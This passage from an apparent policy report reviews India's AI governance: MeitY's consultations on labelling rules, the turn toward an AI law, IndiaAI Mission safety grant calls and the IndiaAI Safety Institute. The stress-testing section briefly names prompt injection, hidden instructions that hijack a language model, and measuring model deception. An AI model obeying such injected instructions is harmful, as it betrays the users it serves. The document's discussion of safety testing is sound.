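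MeitY first set a comment deadline of 14 April. It met platforms and civil society groups on 7 April, and participants in the discussions asked for more time and clarity, according to Outlook Business' *Stakeholders Flag Clarity Concerns Over New IT Rules; Govt Assures Flexibility* (2026). MeitY moved the deadline to 29 April. On 21 April, it proposed that labels stay on screen for the whole length of an AI-generated video, and extended the deadline to 7 May. The original package was open for comment for 38 days, but the label change for only 16. ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026) notes that a label in the opening seconds would no longer be enough. In Outlook Money's *Tighter Norms* (2026), the Internet Freedom Foundation complains of "consultation fatigue" and ad hoc policymaking. The complaint is fair, though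 MeitY did at least put this change out for comment, which it had not done with the removal deadlines.

MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) promised to hold submissions "in fiduciary capacity" and not disclose them to anyone at any stage, so that people could comment freely. This promise may reassure a platform employee or a small group that depends on official goodwill. But it also echoes the wording of the exemption MeitY has used to refuse RTI requests, and it prevents anyone from checking whether the final rules reflect what respondents said.

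An unnamed official told ThePrint in May that the draft had drawn between 4,000 and 7,000 emails, a range that suggests a rough count, and that the ministry had reviewed them all. The official also said that the provision on ordinary users who share news would stay, and expected the final rules by the end of the month, but they were late. In August another official said that MeitY might notify the rule on binding advisories separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026), but it does not appear to have done so by early December. The opposition may have contributed to the delay, though no one at the ministry has said so.

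### How the government came round to an AI law

The government changed its mind about an AI law in less than a year. LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) reported that when MeitY launched the Guidelines, its secretary, S. Krishnan, said there were no immediate plans for a law but the government would act swiftly if the need became urgent. According to the government's press release, the junior minister, Jitin Prasada, told the upper house on 19 December 2025 that a "horizontal" law, one that covers every sector, was not required at that stage.

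By July 2026 Krishnan thought that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (quoted in Pattanaik). He reasoned that existing laws had dealt with the first problems AI raised but the risks were changing, according to Kumar (2026) in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*.

On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) has the fullest account of what he wanted in it. Safety was "the most important point", followed by deepfakes, harm to users, cybersecurity, psychological disorders, skills, and ensuring that no section of society is left behind. He also said that law alone could not regulate AI, that India needed a "techno-legal" solution (legal duties combined with technical tools), and that industry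 had to take the primary responsibility.

On 23 October Vaishnaw went further and said that AI's risks now warrant a law. But the timeline had changed from the promised month to "coming weeks", and EconoTimes noted that he set out no draft obligations.

The consultation paper had still not appeared on 6 December, four weeks after it was due. That day, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to these developments, and presented global concern about AI and encryption as background. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. MeitY may be rethinking what the law should cover, or the delay may be routine.

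### What outsiders can do before the paper appears

Respondents find it hard to raise issues outside a consultation paper's questions, so the weeks before publication are a good time to put forward a proposal. Several people have already done so.

Pattanaik's article, published a week before Vaishnaw's first announcement, is a useful model. It starts with a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because a state computer system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. No law required an official to explain or review the decision. Pattanaik argues for an Act that borrows the EU's risk-based design and holds the state to the same standard as business. Vaishnaw's list of topics focuses on industry and does not mention decisions made by government systems, so anyone who agrees with Pattanaik would do well to say so before the paper comes out. The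 government may be reluctant to bind itself, but it will find the issue harder to avoid if people have raised it.

WITNESS wants developers to build provenance signals, which record how content was made, into their systems, and to follow open standards so that the signals survive a move from one platform to another. MeitY could not easily impose this through the IT Rules, but a new Act could cover developers directly. Groups whose requests failed in the labelling consultation can check whether the ministry disagreed with the request or the old Act did not allow it. Requests that failed because of the old Act's limits are worth making again.

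Others appeal to India's standing abroad. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026), a September opinion piece, urges the government to set an example in AI safety for emerging economies. This argument could be well received, since Vaishnaw has called for the leading AI countries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology.

If the ministry really has delayed the paper to reconsider it in light of advanced models, a short technical note from AI safety researchers may be more useful to officials now than a finished legal text. The note could explain what those models can do and which tests or reporting duties would help. The expert committee, TPEC, is an obvious recipient. Researchers can also ask for a meeting, since MeitY's April discussions showed that it will talk to critics when a proposal causes enough trouble.

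Having a full submission drafted as well would be wise, because MeitY initially allowed about fifteen days for comments on both recent amendments to the IT Rules. It extended both deadlines but did not say in advance that it would.

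## IndiaAI Mission calls and the IndiaAI Safety Institute

The IndiaAI Mission's calls offer grants or partnerships to organisations that will build safety tools for the government, whereas consultations let outsiders comment on a text that officials have already drafted. IndiaAI, the unit that runs the Mission, issued four calls on AI safety between December 2023 and October 2025 and has announced 13 projects from them. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which was to coordinate this work, had still not been formally constituted in October 2026.

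### How the Safety Institute came about

In June 2024, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) of Carnegie India, a think tank, made the case for an Indian institute in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*. They noted that India had endorsed the idea at the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits. They expected companies to support an Indian institute because domestic testing expertise could help avoid burdensome regulation, and they urged the government to bring stakeholders together to discuss it. In September, their colleague Chaudhuri (2024) offered "loose thoughts" on its design in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, after talking to people in industry, government and civil society.

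Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute* reports that MeitY was consulting on the institute's scope, structure and role by October 2024. The law firm Ikigai Law held its own roundtable on the subject, with more than 20 participants from government, industry, embassies and civil society. The MeitY roundtable that Access Now attended on 7 October, "Ensuring AI Safety", was probably part of the same consultation.

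The official record gives few details of that consultation. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, told the upper house in a written answer on 20 December that the government had met representatives of industry, academia, civil society and international bodies (MeitY, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). He did not name them or report what they recommended. Derek O'Brien had asked whether the institute would be an adviser rather than a regulator, and whether the government had a procedure for selecting its members. Prasada addressed neither question in his answer, which covered computing power, student fellowships and 27 planned data labs.

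The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute at the end of January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" model in which the Mission would incubate a central hub, and research institutions and companies would join it and take on projects.

Within about seven months, the government had done what Mohanty and Bharadwaj asked. But ten countries and the EU had already agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, so India had other reasons to want one. Outsiders seem to have had less influence over the institute's membership. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* recommends a network of academia, industry, start-ups and civil society. IndiaAI's announcement lists academia, industry, start-ups and government departments, but not civil society.

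### The first two calls for projects

IndiaAI opened the first call on 22 December 2023, before the Mission began, under an earlier national AI programme. The call closed on 4 February 2024. It offered grants for ten projects of up to two years on ten "responsible AI" themes, including machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data), privacy, explainability and tools for auditing algorithms. The criteria included innovation, feasibility, measurable milestones and collaboration between universities, industry and civil society.

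IndiaAI selected eight of more than 2,000 proposals, or less than 0.4%, according to *IndiaAI Mission selects eight projects to enhance ethical AI development*. It made no awards under two of the themes, algorithm fairness tools and ethical AI frameworks. MeitY refused to release the proposals when MediaNama asked for them, but gave Parliament a list of the winners and their project titles. An annex from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, adds a sentence or two on what each project should produce. Neither list gives the grant amounts.

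The second call opened on 10 December 2024, with a deadline of 9 February 2025. The Press Information Bureau's *Opportunity for Indian Academic and R&D Institutes, Startups, Autonomous bodies & Companies* (2024) lists the call's themes as watermarking and labelling, ethical AI frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection.

This time more than 400 proposals came in. Eight months after the deadline, IndiaAI announced five winners, which the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) lists:

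- Saakshya, a deepfake detection system from IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras;
- AI Vishleshak, which detects deepfakes and forged signatures, from IIT Mandi and the forensic service of Himachal Pradesh;
- a real-time detector of fake voices from IIT Kharagpur;
- a benchmark for gender bias in language models used in agriculture, from Digital Futures Lab, a research group, and Karya, which provides paid data work to people on low incomes;
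- Anvil, a tool for probing the security of generative AI, from the company Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad.

The success rate was at most 1.25%. This is three times the rate in the first round but still very low for an application of 15 to 20 pages, the length IndiaAI set in the first call.

The awards don't match the advertised themes very well. Three of the five went to deepfake detection and none to watermarking, although MeitY made labels on synthetic content compulsory four months later. The other two projects are listed under "bias mitigation" and "penetration testing", which were not among the five themes. The committee may have counted them under ethical frameworks and stress testing. It seems to have interpreted the themes loosely, so a strong proposal that only partly fits one may be worth submitting.

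In both rounds, a "multi-stakeholder committee" evaluated the proposals. IndiaAI's announcements do not name the committee's members or give scores, so a losing applicant cannot learn much from them.

### The call for Safety Institute partners

On 9 May 2025 IndiaAI invited organisations to become the institute's spokes, with a deadline of 9 June that it later extended to 9 July. According to IndiaAI's page for the call, each partner would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" internally. The institute would then assign work to the cells based on their expertise and the areas they had offered to cover, and could change the assignments as needs changed. A partner would therefore have less control over its agenda than a grantee with a fixed project.

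The grants site fundsforNGOs lists the possible areas of work as safety research, legal and ethical frameworks, data standards, training, product development, testing, and AI metrology (the science of measuring what AI systems do). This call is the only one of the four with an obvious place for lawyers and policy researchers.

Joining was also expensive, since partners had to pay at least half of the project costs themselves, according to TICE News' *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem*. They also needed at least three technical staff, one of whom would work at MeitY in New Delhi, and a cell head with more than ten years of AI experience. A large university could meet these requirements, but few advocacy groups could. For those that could, the New Delhi post might be more valuable than the grant, because someone who works beside officials can raise a problem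 before they write a draft.

IndiaAI does not appear to have published a list of chosen partners. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the network exists or whether it includes any civil society group.

### The stress-testing call

In October 2025 IndiaAI returned to one of the second call's themes, which suggests that it had not found what it wanted. IndiaAI's *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool* asked for tools that show how AI systems behave under bad conditions such as cyber-attacks, natural disasters or corrupted data. Each proposal had to cover at least two of four areas:

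- the model's response to unfamiliar data, mixed languages and manipulation such as prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a language model);
- the wider system's response to traffic surges and component failures;
- harmful outputs and worse performance for particular groups, such as speakers of smaller languages;
- data leaks, theft of the model and other misuse.

Much of this is standard AI safety work, but the call was only for usable tools. IndiaAI ruled out "one-off benchmarks lacking reusability" and academic concept notes without deployable software. For example, a researcher with a new way to measure deception in a model would have had to package it as software that a government department could run.

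The grant was at most Rs 1 crore (10 million rupees) for one year. Applicants could not spend it on computers, and IndiaAI would not supply computing power. Overheads could take up no more than 5% of the budget, which is tight for a small organisation that pays for rent and accounting from its grants.

The terms let researchers publish their findings without IndiaAI's approval, but researchers must acknowledge its support, send it a copy of each paper and protect any patentable results first. Grantees keep their intellectual property, though government bodies can have a free licence for non-commercial use, and IndiaAI can take over ownership without compensation "in the interest of Indian sovereignty". As under the first call, investigators also need prior approval to collaborate with any foreign person or institution. Much of the expertise in AI safety is abroad, so applicants would do well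 to name foreign collaborators in the proposal and ask for approval early.

### Which civil society groups could apply

Access for non-profit groups improved from one call to the next, at least on paper.

| Call | Open | Could a non-profit apply alone? | Proposals | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | 22 December 2023 to 4 February 2024 | No category for non-profits | More than 2,000 | 8 projects |
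| Safe and Trusted AI, second round | 10 December 2024 to 9 February 2025 | Probably, as an "autonomous body" | More than 400 | 5 projects |
| Safety Institute partners | 9 May to 9 July 2025 | Yes, if a registered trust or society | No figure found | None found |
| Stress-testing tool | From October 2025 | Yes | No figure found | None found |

The first call was open to academic and research organisations, start-ups and companies. Research organisations had to offer degree courses, which excluded most independent institutes. The safest way for a non-profit to take part was to join an eligible applicant as a partner. But Civic Data Labs won on its own with ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit that helps citizens take part in algorithm audits. The list of winners does not give the category it applied under.

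IndiaAI added "autonomous bodies" to the eligible applicants for the second call. In India the term usually means organisations that the government funds but does not run directly, so a small charity might well have assumed it did not qualify. In the stress-testing call, IndiaAI defined the term to include non-profit organisations. If the same definition applied in the second round, non-profits could apply alone then too. Digital Futures Lab and Karya won without a university partner.

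The partner call was open to trusts and registered societies, two legal forms that many Indian non-profits take. But the eligibility rules also required at least 51% Indian shareholding, which makes little sense for a body without shareholders. A trust or society should ask IndiaAI for a written answer on how this rule applies to it before spending weeks on an application.

None of the four calls had an applicant category for individuals. The note for the second call invited "individuals", but the official list of eligible applicants contains only organisations. An independent researcher would have had to join an eligible organisation. In the first and fourth calls, universities were supposed to have regular faculty lead the bid, so a doctoral student could do the work but not lead. IndiaAI stated eligibility more clearly in a separate challenge on cancer care, which explicitly welcomed non-governmental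 organisations and barred individuals and unregistered teams.

### How far the institute has got

Official descriptions of the institute's status contradict one another. The partner call of May 2025 says that it "has been established", and in March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already working. A later government statement, reprinted in Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission Strengthens AI Driven Governance Through Collaboration and Innovation*, says that it "is being established". On 7 October 2026, Business Standard reported the Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, as saying that more projects would follow once the institute was formally constituted. Most likely, the institute has existed since early 2025 as a label for the Mission's safety work, without the staff or legal form of a separate body. A week before Shrivastava spoke, the Hindustan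 Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) was still calling for one.

The institute does not appear to have published a model evaluation, technical standard or risk framework of its own. The statement in Vikaspedia lists safety research, standards and testing as the institute's tasks, but gives no finished examples. At the same event as Shrivastava, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had yet to produce "a single AI safety benchmark". His claim is sweeping, but he is well placed to judge, since IIT Jodhpur leads two of the 13 projects. Digital Futures Lab and Karya are working on a benchmark, though a fairly narrow one.

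Shrivastava put the number of safety projects at 13, the sum of the eight and five from the first two rounds, so the stress-testing call had apparently added none a year after it opened. Groups that want to apply next time should watch for the institute to be formally constituted. Meanwhile, they could find a university partner and turn their methods into working software.

### Whether the funded work has reached policy

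The most direct route to policy is through the Telecommunication Engineering Center, the telecommunications department's standards body, which is a partner in three of the first eight projects. In one, it is working with IIIT Delhi on a fairness certificate for AI systems. An assessor would judge the risk of bias, choose the metrics, and then test the system. A standards body can turn a method like this into something government buyers ask for, and the telecom regulator's planned AI guidelines would be a natural place to use it. There is no public sign yet that either has happened.

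The deepfake projects have a similar chance to influence policy. Since February 2026 the IT Rules have required large platforms to check uploaders' declarations with technical tools, and critics doubt that the tools are reliable. Teams that build detectors with public money will learn how often they fail on Indian languages and on recordings from cheap phones, and MeitY needs that evidence. The teams could not have influenced the original draft, though, because IndiaAI announced their selection only 15 days before MeitY published the draft.

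The government already cites the projects as if they were safeguards. In December 2025 a member of the lower house asked whether India had audit mechanisms for AI systems that handle personal data. In reply, MeitY's *Accountability and Audit Mechanisms for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described data protection law and the eight first-round projects, but did not say that anyone had used the projects' results in an audit. The statement in Vikaspedia lists all 13 projects among the steps meant to keep the government's own AI fair and open to independent audit, but describes them only as "selected" and under way.

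The same statement reports much more progress on the Mission's challenges for practical applications. The Union Public Service Commission, which recruits civil servants, has begun to deploy face-matching software from one challenge to catch impostors in examinations. The cybercrime centre has integrated another winner's software for sorting complaints. A fairness test or a citizens' audit ought to cover these systems, and the Mission is already paying for tools to do both, but nothing in the statement suggests that anyone has used those tools on them. A grantee could offer to run such an audit, which would also give the tool its first official user.

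IndiaAI selected the first eight projects in 2024 and allowed up to two years for each, so some may only now be finishing. This partly explains why the calls have so far produced research and tools in development, but no rule, standard or official risk framework traceable to them.

### The AI Impact Summit

The Mission also invited outsiders to take part in the India-AI Impact Summit, which the government held in New Delhi in February 2026. Organisations could apply to host official events beforehand, between 11 August 2025 and 31 January 2026. IndiaAI judged applicants partly on their record and wanted a report within seven days of each event. A second call, for events at the summit itself, was open to organisations worldwide, according to IndiaAI.

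These events gave some hosts access to senior officials. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at Oxford University, held one with two think tanks, Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation. Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, attended. The meeting was closed to the public, which its official status allowed.

The best-documented result of the summit is a list of tasks that government officials would like AI to help with. According to Vikaspedia, the Cabinet Secretariat followed the prime minister's instructions at the summit and collected 762 of these "problem statements" from 62 ministries and departments, then passed them to MeitY. If MeitY published the list, safety researchers could see where the government plans to use AI next and offer to test those systems before they go live.
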